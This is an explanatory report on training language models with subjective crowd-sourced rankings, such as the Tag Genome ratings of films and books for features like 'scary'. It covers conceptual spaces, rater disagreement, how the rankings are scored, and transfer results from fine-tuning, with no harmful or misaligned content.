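# Subjective crowd-sourced rankings as training data for language models, and whose opinion they encode

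## Graded features, rankings and conceptual spaces

A graded feature is a property that something can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as the sweetness of a food or the scariness of a film. Programs that recommend films or answer questions need information about such features, and researchers have tried to extract it from large language models. Training a model further on rankings from ordinary people, such as which film is scarier or which book is darker, can improve the results. But people disagree about these rankings, which raises the questions of how much a model can learn from them and whose opinion it ends up with.

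Someone who has just watched *The Shining* might ask for a similar film that is less scary. A knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, can supply the film's director, year and genre, but these don't help much. If the database marks every film as either horror or not horror, the only way to find a less scary one is to leave horror altogether, and the person probably wanted something slightly milder. A good answer depends on how scary each film is compared with the others, and on what else makes a film resemble *The Shining*, so that those other qualities can stay the same.

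Requests for something similar to a known item, but with more or less of some quality, are common enough to have their own branch of research on recommender systems. The Tag Genome suits these requests well. It consists of two public datasets, one of films and one of books, in which people scored how far words such as "funny" apply. In *Tag Genome Dataset Released*, jvig advertised the film data with a search for something similar but "less big budget and more cerebral". In *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, the study that prompted most of the questions in this report, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) give healthy recipes and child-friendly cities as further examples of things that yes-or-no facts describe badly.

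### Conceptual spaces

Kumar and colleagues take their framework for this knowledge from cognitive science. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, represents each thing as a point in a geometric space. The point's coordinates are the thing's values on "quality dimensions", which are the ways things can be alike or different, such as temperature, weight or pitch. The closer two points are, the more similar the two things are.

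Three films and two features are enough to see how it works. The numbers are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Film | Scariness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 9 | 1 |
| *An American Werewolf in London* | 7 | 5 |
| *School of Rock* | 1 | 8 |

*The Shining* is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5, from *An American Werewolf in London* and √(8² + 7²), or about 10.6, from *School of Rock*. We can now answer the request for something similar but less scary mechanically, by picking the nearest film with a lower scariness score, which is *An American Werewolf in London*. The same method works with thousands of films and dozens of features.

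In this picture a concept is a region, and Gärdenfors's main claim is that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points is also in it. If *The Shining* and *An American Werewolf in London* both count as horror, then so does a film halfway between them, with scariness 8 and funniness 3. A word for films that are either terrifying or entirely harmless, and nothing in between, would break this rule, and it is hard to think of a language whose speakers would want one. Convexity also fits the well-known psychological finding that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others (a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is). A convex region has a middle, and the best examples are near it.

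Gärdenfors thinks the axes have several sources. Some are innate, and others come from culture or science. Children have to learn some of them, and small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. He also separates dimensions as people experience them from dimensions as science measures them. For example, how heavy a hammer feels in the hand is different from its mass on the scales. Scariness is only an experienced dimension, so no instrument can settle an argument about it. But Gärdenfors cites a suggestion by the psychologist Jennifer Freyd that conceptual spaces take the shape they do because people in a community have to share knowledge. If that is right, members of one community should roughly agree on the axes, though they could still put the same film at different points.

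Kumar and colleagues simplify the framework by treating each dimension as a ranking, so the scariness column above becomes first, second, third. They do this because people can often order things they cannot classify. For example, it is easier to say which of two recipes is healthier than to say which recipes are healthy. Scariness also has no natural unit, so a score of 7 means little except that it is higher than 6. Gärdenfors gives this simplification some support, since he holds that judgements of similarity usually "generate an ordering relation" and that some dimensions have no more structure than that.

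A ranking does not preserve the size of the gaps between scores. *An American Werewolf in London* ranks one place below *The Shining* and one place above *School of Rock*, although its score is 2 points from the first and 6 from the second. That difference matters to a viewer who wants a slightly milder film. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) criticise their own earlier method for losing this information.

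### Why text is a poor teacher

People can supply the coordinates for a conceptual space, but collecting them is slow. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert, 2023) used the best data on taste as its reference. Those data cover 590 foods on six dimensions, and required twelve experienced tasters, 55 hours of laboratory training and eight months of scoring. For many domains, nobody knows which dimensions to use. Gärdenfors called this the main obstacle in 2004, and *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), a study of chess strategies, still describes it as a difficulty, especially for abstract concepts.

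Text is cheap and plentiful by comparison, but people rarely write down the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme named this problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed". Their explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already assume that a pencil is yellow, so speakers mention its colour only when it is different, such as blue.

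Colour is a convenient test because most people know the right answer. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of books. They had crowd workers rate the usual colours of 521 objects and compared the ratings with the predictions of language models of the time. The predictions matched the text more closely than they matched the workers' ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the best model picked that colour 43% of the time, about as often as counting phrases in the books would.

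Model size made a large difference. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on the same objects, with five worked examples in each prompt. The largest GPT-3 model reached 82% on the single-colour objects and Google's largest PaLM model reached 81%. A large enough model can therefore partly overcome reporting bias, at least for colour. More recent results are consistent with this, but they depend on the task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared two tasks on the same 93 words. Models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when asked for a score on a named dimension, but only 31.8% when asked to describe the words freely. Asking a model how scary a film is belongs to the first, easier kind of task.

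Scariness differs from colour in two ways. The first is that people rarely write down how scary a film is unless it is scary. Reviewers call *The Shining* terrifying, but hardly anyone notes that *Driving Miss Daisy* is not, and few people compare unrelated films. Derrac and Schockaert (2015), in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, searched the web for sentences of the form "*The Shining* is more ... than *The Hunger Games*" and found none. Chatterjee and colleagues see the same problem with food. A model can learn from text that bananas are sweet, but it has little text from which to learn whether chicken is sweeter than cheese. Models will probably be least accurate in the middle of a ranking.

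The other difference is that a rater whose colour ratings are far from everyone else's has nearly always made a mistake, while a rater who finds *The Shining* dull has not misread the question. Paik and colleagues threw out ten sets of colour ratings that ran against the average, including one from a rater who had scored stop signs as equally red, yellow and green and had probably pictured a traffic light.

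### Earlier attempts

Derrac and Schockaert avoided the shortage of comparisons by deriving rankings from reviews. They gathered reviews of 15,000 films and counted the words in each film's reviews, giving extra weight to words distinctive of that film. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the films in a space of up to 200 dimensions, so that films with similar reviews lay close together. The axes of that space had no meaning of their own, so the researchers looked for meaningful directions. For each of some 22,900 words and phrases, such as "violent", they looked for the flat boundary that best separated films whose reviews contained it from films whose reviews did not. The direction at right angles to the boundary points towards "more violent", and the order of the films along it is a ranking. Other researchers found similar directions in word embeddings, which represent each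 word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear around it.

The rankings were usable, but the labels were weaker than the ones people had supplied. For 2,450 pairs of popular films, Derrac and Schockaert asked raters which of four descriptions best captured how one film differed from the other. Raters chose the Tag Genome's description 6,563 times and those from the two versions of the new method a combined 4,732 times. Kumar and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that methods of this family are also limited because they fit each feature separately, so nothing learned about "violent" helps with a feature that was not in the training data.

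Large language models made it possible to rank foods by querying a model directly, without the geometry. Chatterjee and colleagues gave GPT-3, now several generations old, sentences such as "apple tastes sweet" and ranked the foods by the probability the model assigned to the last word. The results were mixed. GPT-3 ranked cooked green cabbage 49th out of 590 foods for sweetness, while the tasters ranked it 512th, and it ranked a cracker with Nutella 324th, while the tasters ranked it 5th. DeBERTa, a model several hundred times smaller, ranked sweetness better but did worse on bitterness and umami. It had the advantage of extra training, which GPT-3 did not get, on about 51,000 examples of which properties everyday things do and do not have.

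### Fine-tuning and how to score it

That further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific dataset is called fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model on taste, one might show it thousands of questions like "Does banana taste sweeter than chicken?" with the right answers, and adjust the model a little each time to make the right answer more probable.

A model fine-tuned on foods such as bananas and chicken should get better at judging those foods. Transfer, an improvement on features or domains absent from the fine-tuning data, is more useful because nobody will convene a trained panel for every feature of a film or a city. For example, if a model's accuracy at judging the roughness of rocks rises from 55% to 65% after it trains only on food, the ten-point gain is transfer. DeBERTa's success with sweetness looks like transfer, since none of its 51,000 training examples concerned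 sweetness, but Chatterjee and colleagues gave no score for the model before fine-tuning, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Both usual scores use a reference ranking that the researchers treat as correct. Suppose the reference order for scariness is *The Shining*, *An American Werewolf in London*, *School of Rock*, and a model swaps the last two.

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two things has more of a feature. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model agrees with the reference. Three films make three pairs, so a model that gets two right has an accuracy of 67%. Guessing gives 50% on average. The number of pairs grows quickly (590 foods make 173,755), so researchers usually test a sample.

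Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, compares whole rankings. For each item, take the difference d between its place in the model's ranking and its place in the reference. With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the example the differences are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings score 1, a complete reversal scores −1 and random orderings average 0. Because the formula squares the differences, ranking cabbage 463 places too high lowers ρ far more than ranking a hundred foods a few places out. ρ is easy to confuse with pairwise accuracy. GPT-3's best ρ for sweetness was 0.55, a moderate success, and DeBERTa's was 0.69, but a pairwise accuracy of 55% would be barely better than tossing a coin.

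Neither score tests the reference itself. This hardly matters for the height of objects, which can be checked with a tape measure, and for taste there is at least a trained panel. For the scariness of films, the reference is only the answers of a crowd of volunteers. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that even such rankings are effective training data, but warned that what a model learns from them can at best represent a majority opinion. These claims raise two questions. Do noisy, subjective rankings teach a model useful representations of graded features? And do those representations carry one majority opinion that misleads the people who later rely on them?

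## How movie and book tags were rated, and why raters differ

The two halves of the Tag Genome, which gave Kumar and colleagues their film and book rankings, come from quite different crowds.

The film ratings come from MovieLens, a film recommendation website that the research group GroupLens runs at the University of Minnesota. GroupLens asked users how strongly a tag, such as "violent", applied to a film they had watched, such as *The Godfather*. Users chose a score from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly), or answered "not sure". The files that GroupLens released contain 58,903 answers from 679 users, or about 87 each. "Not sure" accounts for 7,740 of the answers, which leaves 51,163 tag ratings.

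The book ratings come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for pay. According to GroupLens, which also hosts these data, 986 workers gave 145,825 answers about some 2,500 books and 727 tags, using the same scale. Excluding "not sure" answers leaves 112,887, so book raters were unsure about 23% of the time, compared with 13% for film raters. The two datasets share 512 tags, so a researcher can compare "funny" films with "funny" books.

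The public files identify each rater only by a number, with no age, gender or country, so nobody can use them to check whether younger and older people disagree about what is scary. The film raters were interested enough in films to use a recommendation site, and they answered about films they had chosen to watch. This probably affects tags like "scary", since people who can't stand horror have mostly not seen *The Shining* and its scores come mainly from people who tolerate horror.

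### Tag ratings and three other kinds of number

The same files contain three other kinds of number that are easy to confuse with tag ratings.

| Number | What it records | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag rating | How strongly one person thinks a tag applies | 51,163 | 112,887 |
| Star rating | How much one person enjoyed the item | 28,490,116 | 5,152,656 |
| Tag count | How many people attached a tag to the item | 212,704 | 239,252 |
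| Predicted score | An algorithm's estimate of how strongly a tag applies | 10,551,656 | 6,814,898 |

A star rating measures enjoyment, so someone who hates being frightened might give *The Shining* one star and still score it 5 for "scary". The two kinds of rating are easy to confuse in the book data because both run from 1 to 5.

A tag count measures how many people chose to attach a word. Popular films get more tags of every kind, and a missing tag can mean either that the word doesn't fit or that nobody thought to add it. The book counts are even less direct because they come from "shelves", the lists that users of the website Goodreads make to organise their books.

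The film release includes predicted scores because nobody could ask people about every combination of its 9,734 films and 1,084 tags. There are more than ten million combinations, and people rated at most one in 260 of them. Two algorithms fill in the rest. The older one is a regression, a formula that weighs eight clues, including whether anyone has attached the tag to the film, how often the word appears in the film's reviews, how closely the film's reviews and other tags match the tag in meaning, and the film's average star rating. It learns how much weight to give each clue from the tag ratings. *Revisiting the Tag Relevance Prediction Problem* (Kotkov, Maslov and Neovius, 2021) introduced the newer algorithm, a small neural network called TagDL. TagDL uses the same eight clues but also takes the tag's identity as input, so it can learn that a clue matters more for some tags than for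 others. On ratings left out of its training, TagDL missed the rater's score by 0.81 points on average, compared with 0.83 for the regression and 1.45 for always guessing the average score.

Both algorithms turn a small number of human judgements into a complete table, which is convenient for a recommender system. GroupLens' *Tag Genome Data Set README*, which accompanies an earlier release of predicted scores, warns that those scores may be slightly less accurate for very obscure films, which have less data. Predicted scores are also a problem for anyone who wants to know what people think, because the average star rating is one of the inputs, so a film's score for "funny" depends partly on how much people liked it.

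The size of their lists confirms that Kumar and colleagues used the tag ratings. They had 82 films for "scary", whereas the predicted scores would have given them thousands.

### From scores to comparisons

To build the rankings, Kumar and colleagues took every adjective tag with ratings for at least 15 films or books. They then selected by hand the ones that name graded features, which left 38 adjectives for films and 32 for books.

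The film lists range from 17 films for "melancholic" to 241 for "surreal". All 38 together contain 2,629 entries, a small part of the 40,013 film-tag pairs that people rated. Among the books, "dark" has 659 entries and "literary" has 525, together more than a third of all book entries. Some adjectives mean nearly the same thing, such as "scary" and "frightening". Others, such as "boring" for films and "cool" for books, are close to judgments of quality, so ratings for them are hard to separate from enjoyment.

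Kumar and colleagues trained and tested their models on comparisons, so the scores had to become pairs. Here is how that works for four films, with invented raters and scores:

| Film | Scores for "scary" | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 5 (Ana), 4 (Ben) | 4.5 |
| *An American Werewolf in London* | 4 (Ana) | 4 |
| *Scream* | 4 (Carl) | 4 |
| *School of Rock* | 1 (Ben) | 1 |

Four films make six pairs. *The Shining* is scarier than each of the other three, and *An American Werewolf in London* and *Scream* are both scarier than *School of Rock*, which makes five comparisons. The sixth pair, *An American Werewolf in London* and *Scream*, is a tie.

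A researcher can drop a tied pair, pick a winner at random, or answer "no" in both orders. Kumar and colleagues label a pair 1 if the first item has the higher value and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this rule gives a tie "no" in both orders, but they state no separate rule for ties. The choice matters because ties must be common. If each film has one score and the scores are spread evenly over the five points, about a fifth of all pairs are tied, and the share rises if raters favour some points over others.

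The example also shows that training data can contain comparisons that no rater made. Only two of the six pairs have both films scored by the same person. Ana scored *The Shining* and *An American Werewolf in London*, and Ben scored *The Shining* and *School of Rock*. The tie is between Ana's 4 and Carl's 4. If Carl never gives a 5, his 4 may mean more than hers, and *Scream* should be higher. O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee suggest handling such biases by treating ratings as an ordered set of preferences instead of absolute values. Applying this to each rater separately would keep only the two comparisons that Ana and Ben made. It requires raters who have scored several films for the same tag.

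### How far apart the scores are

Measuring how much raters differ requires at least two scores for the same film and tag. Kotkov and colleagues found that only 5,942 of the 40,013 film-tag pairs had more than one, so disagreement can't be measured for the other 85%. GroupLens' documentation doesn't give this breakdown for the books, but anyone could calculate it from the raw answers. Kumar and colleagues describe the two datasets together and say that most items had only one rater.

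Where there were several scores, Kotkov and colleagues calculated their standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. These standard deviations averaged 0.74. Two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, have a standard deviation of 0.71 by the usual formula for samples, so raters of the same film were often about a point apart on a scale whose ends are only four points apart.

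The researchers expected ratings to vary more for subjective tags, which they defined as those based only on personal beliefs or feelings, such as "bad acting". They counted tags such as "courtroom" and "dogs" as objective, along with all film genres. The mean standard deviation was 0.87 for subjective tags and 0.71 for objective ones. The difference is statistically significant, although one sentence in the paper's conclusion mistakenly reverses its direction.

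The 0.71 is the more surprising figure, because whether a film has dogs in it is hardly a matter of taste, yet people still gave different scores. Squaring the two figures gives variances of about 0.50 and 0.76, so objective tags show roughly two thirds as much variation as subjective ones. If the same causes produce that much variation in subjective tags, taste accounts for only the remaining third. That third may be an overestimate, because most films contain no courtroom and most people can safely answer 1, while scores for "beautiful scenery" have more room to vary in both directions.

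The line between the two kinds of tag is also unclear. Two judges sorted the tags independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They finally settled on 263 subjective tags out of 1,084. If each had started with about that many, a kappa of 0.4 means they agreed on roughly 78% of tags, compared with 63% by chance. Kotkov and colleagues accept that subjectivity may be a matter of degree and that a different sorting might change their findings.

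In a later study, *Rating consistency is consistently underrated* (2022), Glowacka, Kotkov and colleagues looked at why people's ratings differ. They first interviewed people about possible reasons, then ran a survey on Mechanical Turk that collected 6,070 new ratings from 665 raters, covering 142 films and 80 tags. About 45% of the ratings differed from the most common rating for the same film and tag. This includes small differences, such as a 4 when most people chose 5, but it is still a lot, given that people picking numbers at random would differ from the most common rating less than 80% of the time.

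The best predictor of whether a rating was inconsistent was how easy the rater had found it. Glowacka and colleagues conclude that people are at least partly aware of how good their own ratings are. Researchers could therefore ask raters how easy each answer was and give less weight to the difficult ones. But raters also found subjective tags, such as "funny" and "boring", harder to rate, so this would discount some real differences of opinion along with the mistakes.

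### Why two people give different scores

Kotkov and colleagues mention that raters may differ for reasons besides taste, such as forgetting parts of a film, using the scale differently or misunderstanding the tag. Raters may also make slips like clicking the wrong button. Only some of these causes would recur if the same person rated the same film again.

| Cause | Would it recur? | What would expose it |
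|---|---|---|
| A slip | Rarely | Asking again |
| A forgotten scene | Often | Showing the film again |
| A different use of the scale | Yes | Asking which of two films is scarier |
| A different meaning of the word | Usually | Defining the tag |
| A different reaction to the film | Yes | It remains after the other checks |

Random error is the variation in ratings that would cancel out if the same people rated again many times, and disagreement is the variation that would remain. Slips are the clearest example of random error. The distinction matters for training data because averaging over more raters removes random error but only hides disagreement.

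Some stable differences between raters reflect how they use the scale rather than what they think of the films. A strict scorer may consistently give nothing above a 3 but put the films in exactly the same order as everyone else. Comparisons avoid this problem, and there is some evidence that this makes a difference. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) examined cases where different people had compared the same two films. To the researchers' surprise, "funny" was among the third of attributes on which people agreed most. Glowacka and colleagues, who collected scores, give "funny" as an example of an inconsistent tag. Both results can be true if people agree on which of two films is funnier but not on whether the funnier one deserves a 4 or a 5. However, the comparison study defined agreement generously, since it included every case in which either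 person had no preference.

Words with several meanings are harder to deal with. One rater may call a film funny because it is silly and another because its satire is sharp. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested whether an algorithm can detect such differences. The researchers replaced the MovieLens tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with "funny". The original tags showed which sense each user had meant, but the algorithm didn't have access to them. It separated the senses, and its predictions of who would use the tag for which film improved greatly. So an algorithm can recover different meanings when people have tagged enough films. Because the researchers created the ambiguity themselves, the test can't show how much of the variation in real ratings of "funny" comes from raters using the word in different senses.

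Some disagreements are not clearly about either meaning or taste. Viewers who agree on what "predictable" means may still disagree about a film, because someone who has seen fifty murder mysteries recognises a twist that surprises everyone else. Even a single viewer may struggle to score a film that is terrifying for an hour and then ridiculous. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, point out that ordinary rating methods often fail to separate this ambiguity in the item from disagreement between raters. A 3 could come from someone who finds the film moderately scary or from someone who can't decide between 1 and 5.

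### Telling random error from disagreement

Random error and disagreement can produce exactly the same totals. Suppose that two groups of six people each answer three questions about which film is scarier. Each question sets a film about ghosts against a film about a human killer:

1. *The Ring* or *The Silence of the Lambs*
2. *The Grudge* or *Psycho*
3. *The Amityville Horror* or *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre*

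Their invented answers, in order, are:

| Raters | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | killer, ghost, ghost | ghost, ghost, ghost |
| C and D | ghost, killer, ghost | ghost, ghost, ghost |
| E and F | ghost, ghost, killer | killer, killer, killer |

In both groups, every question splits four to two in favour of the ghost film, so the majority ranking is the same, as is any measure of agreement that uses only these totals. But in the first group, everyone finds ghosts scarier and answers carelessly about a third of the time. In the second, everyone answers carefully, and four people are more afraid of ghosts while two are more afraid of killers.

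A ranking that puts the ghost films first is right for all six people in the first group. In the second group, it is always wrong for E and F, so they will get poor recommendations no matter how carefully anyone collects the data.

Asking the same people the questions again would help tell the groups apart. If people in the first group choose the killer film a third of the time, independently each time, they will repeat their earlier answer with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56%. People in the second group will repeat it every time. Adding more raters would not help, because with 600 people the totals would be about 400 to 200 in either case.

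Another way is to look at several answers from the same person, as the table allows. In the first group, someone who chose the killer film one time chose the ghost film the other two times. In the second, a person's first answer predicts the rest. This method requires raters who have judged many of the same items, and the Tag Genome has few of them. For films, though, GroupLens kept the same ID number for each user across its files, so a researcher could in principle link a person's tag ratings to their star ratings and check whether people who love ghost films score them differently for "scary". This can't be done with the book data, because the tag ratings come from Mechanical Turk and the star ratings from Goodreads.

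Language researchers rarely ask people to rate the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. They also ran an experiment with four tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive or whether its tone is positive. For each task, they picked 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed and asked people to label them twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds.

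Two different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time on average, while the same person gave the same label twice only 74.2% of the time. If all the variation were random error, these figures would be about equal, because another person's answer would predict someone's second answer as well as their own first answer did. The 7.5-point gap therefore suggests some stable disagreement. But people contradicted themselves 25.8% of the time, so on these figures about three quarters of the differences between people would have appeared even without stable disagreements.

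That share may not apply to films. The experiment was small, it used items known to be difficult, and choosing a label for a sentence is different from remembering how scary a film was. Still, the experiment shows that a large spread in ratings is weak evidence of a large difference in opinion.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that self-agreement would reveal why people differ. They expected people to disagree with each other but be consistent with themselves on subjective items, and to be inconsistent in both ways on ambiguous ones. Two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels had no significant relation to self-agreement or to agreement between people. The two researchers also often disagreed about the labels, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Repeat ratings can therefore measure how much of the variation is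 stable, but they may not be enough to explain it.

### Star ratings and votes

Star ratings are another way to learn about films, and the film data has more than 500 of them for every tag rating. But they have distortions of their own, and some of these can affect the predicted tag scores, which are based partly on the average star rating.

One distortion is self-selection. Suppose horror fans would give a film 4.5 stars and everyone else would give it 2. If half the population are fans, the average opinion is 3.25. But if nine out of ten people who watch and rate the film are fans, the website will show 4.25. No individual rating is mistaken, and more ratings from the same kind of audience will not correct the average.

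The make-up of the audience can affect ratings even outside niche genres. Stroube (2024), in *Status and consensus*, found that male audiences, compared with female ones, rated films with a female lead lower than films with a male lead. They also disagreed more about the quality of films with a female lead. The average rating of such a film therefore depends partly on the share of its raters who are men.

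People also judge things against different standards. Meister and Reinholtz (2022), in *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not*, argue that people rate each product within its own frame of reference, which includes their expectations about quality. Four stars for a cheap slasher film may mean that it is good compared with other cheap slasher films. Tag ratings could have the same problem. Someone who compares *Spirited Away* with other animated films might score it 4 for "scary", while someone who compares it with *The Exorcist* might score it 1.

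Public ratings can influence later ones as well. People who see a high rating are more likely to try the product, and their ratings then affect what later people see. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) studied the consequences in an online experiment with simulated markets. In some markets all consumers had the same tastes, and ratings raised their earnings by helping them find better products. In others, different products were best for different types of consumer. The combined ratings in these markets left average earnings unchanged but shifted earnings towards whichever type the early ratings happened to favour. Early ratings can therefore make the public score reflect one group's taste, even if that group is no larger than the others.

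The tag surveys are less exposed to this than the tags users attach in public, because the surveys asked people directly for their own scores. Someone who sees that others have tagged a film "scary" may add the same tag or choose the film for that reason. Both algorithms that predict scores use these public tags as input.

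## What fine-tuning on tag rankings teaches a model

Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested for transfer, such as whether training a model on comparisons of films helps it compare foods. This suits noisy tag ratings, because the researchers could train on the tags and test on much more reliable rankings, such as the trained tasters' rankings of foods. The rock rankings cover 30 types of rock with 12 pictures of each, and 20 raters judged every picture on features such as roughness and shininess.

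### Two ways to train on comparisons

The pairwise method puts both items into one question, such as "This question is about two rivers: Is River Thames longer than Seine?" Kumar and colleagues first tried one fixed wording for every feature, but it sounded unnatural and was sometimes ambiguous. For example, if a model has to rank people "higher" by date of birth, it isn't clear whether the youngest or the oldest comes first.

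As a language model reads the question, it builds up a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers added a small layer that combines these numbers into a single value z, and then converts z into a probability p that the answer is yes:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the e inside it is the mathematical constant 2.718. Training tries to reduce the loss, which for one comparison is

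−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)],

where t is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the model gives yes a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22 when yes is right and 1.61 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes cost the most. The pairwise models trained for 12,500 steps on eight comparisons at a time, or 100,000 comparisons in all.

This method does not ensure that a model's answers are consistent. A model can answer that *The Ring* is scarier than *Psycho*, *Psycho* scarier than *The Grudge*, and *The Grudge* scarier than *The Ring*.

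The pointwise method rules this out by asking about one item at a time, as in "Is River Thames among the longest rivers?", and producing a score w for it. Nobody knows the correct score for a film's scariness, so the training still uses comparisons. The model's probability that item a has more of the feature than item b is

p = σ(w(a) − w(b)).

If *The Shining* has a score of 2 and *School of Rock* has −1, the difference is 3 and the model assigns a 95% probability to *The Shining* being scarier. The loss is the same as before, summed over all pairs in a batch. Eight items make 28 pairs, so the 1,500 training steps covered about 42,000 comparisons. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

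The pointwise method needs far fewer questions than the pairwise one, only 590 to rank 590 foods, but it was usually less accurate. After training on numerical facts, Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, averaged 68.1% across all test features with the pairwise method and 62.5% with the pointwise one. Two older Llama models also did better with the pairwise method, while Mistral-7B did slightly worse. The pairwise advantage may be specific to fine-tuning. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), comparisons helped when the researchers fine-tuned a model to score texts but not when they only prompted one.

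### Turning comparisons into a ranking

A pairwise model still needs a way to combine its answers into one ranking, and Kumar and colleagues tried two. The counting method scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it was in. The other method uses a support vector machine to find a weight for each item, aiming to put each winner clearly ahead of the item it beat.

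Suppose a model has made only three comparisons. It judged *The Shining* scarier than *An American Werewolf in London*, that film scarier than *Scream*, and *Scream* scarier than *School of Rock*.

| Film | Wins | Losses | Counting score | Support vector weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *An American Werewolf in London* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *Scream* | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
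| *School of Rock* | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Counting doesn't account for which films each film was compared with, so the two in the middle tie even though the model compared them directly. The support vector method recovers the full order. When comparisons contradict each other, it allows some violations but minimizes their size.

In practice, the support vector and counting rankings were about equally accurate. With 30 comparisons per food, their average Spearman correlations with the tasters' rankings were 0.61 and 0.60, respectively. With five comparisons per food, both averaged 0.56. The pointwise model scored only 0.47, about the same as GPT-3 in the earlier study by Chatterjee and colleagues.

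### Training on films, testing on food

Kumar and colleagues had four main sources of training data:

| Source | Features | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 20 | Recorded numbers for 16 kinds of thing, such as the length of rivers and the population of cities |
| Tags | 70 | Adjectives for films and books |
| Taste | 6 | 590 foods |
| Rocks | 7 | 30 types of rock |

They trained models on one or more of these and tested them on the others, with 500 random pairs for each taste and rock feature. The averages below, in percent, come from their per-feature results for the pairwise method.

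| Training data | Taste, Llama3-8B | Rocks, Llama3-8B | Taste, Llama2-13B | Rocks, Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, three examples in the prompt | 50.9 | 50.3 | – | – |
| Ten largest Wikidata features | 67.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 58.7 |
| All Wikidata features | 64.5 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| Tags | 69.7 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
| Taste | – | 64.6 | – | 63.1 |
| Wikidata, tags and rocks | 70.5 | – | 68.2 | – |
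| Wikidata, tags and taste | – | 67.3 | – | 63.8 |

Training on tags raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on taste from chance level to 69.7%, even though the training data contained no comparisons of foods. The much larger GPT-4 scored 69.8% without fine-tuning. However, a model trained on Wikidata, tags and rocks still gave some odd answers to everyday questions, such as ranking a spaceship as the best vehicle for a long family trip.

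Kumar and colleagues also write that training on Wikidata alone gives "clearly worse results" on both taste and rocks. For Llama3-8B, this holds for taste, where tags lead by 5.2 points, but the two are level on rocks. The pattern is similar for the older Llama2-13B, where tags lead by 7.6 points on taste and 1.1 on rocks.

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error for one feature is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points, so two models could easily differ by four or five points on a single feature without either being better. Averaging over six taste features reduces the standard error to about 0.9, or about 1.2 for the difference between two such averages. The 5.2-point lead on taste is more than four times that last standard error. The lead appears on all six features, although sweetness, with a gap of 12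 points, contributes more than a third of it.

The tags' lead shrinks to 1.8 points against the ten largest Wikidata features, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the other ten features made Llama3-8B worse at taste, even though two of them describe food (its water footprint and the heat of chillies). For Llama2-13B, the tags' lead over the smaller Wikidata set is still 5.1 points.

These calculations treat the 500 pairs as independent. That overstates the evidence for rocks, because 30 types make only 435 different pairs, and an unusual rock affects 29 of them. Randomness in training matters less. When the researchers trained one of their best models four times, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.6 points or less for five of the taste features, but 2.5 points for sourness.

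Even where training on tags gives better results than training on Wikidata, it isn't clear that the tags' subjectivity is the reason. The tags cover 70 features and Wikidata covers 20, so a model trained on tags is also trained on a wider range of questions. A fairer test would use the same number of features from each source.

Neither this study nor its sequel tested a tag-trained model on other tags, for example by training on "dark" and "funny" and testing on "scary". The results therefore show that training on film and book ratings helps with food, but leave open whether it helps with films and books. The models that ranked films had trained on other data, and Llama3-8B reached 69.0% on film tags after training only on Wikidata.

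### Teaching or drawing out

Kumar and colleagues infer that their models already had the knowledge they showed on unseen domains, and that fine-tuning drew it out rather than teaching it. A comparison between *The Shining* and *School of Rock* contains no information about anchovies, so a model that ranks anchovies as salty after fine-tuning on films must have learned about anchovies earlier.

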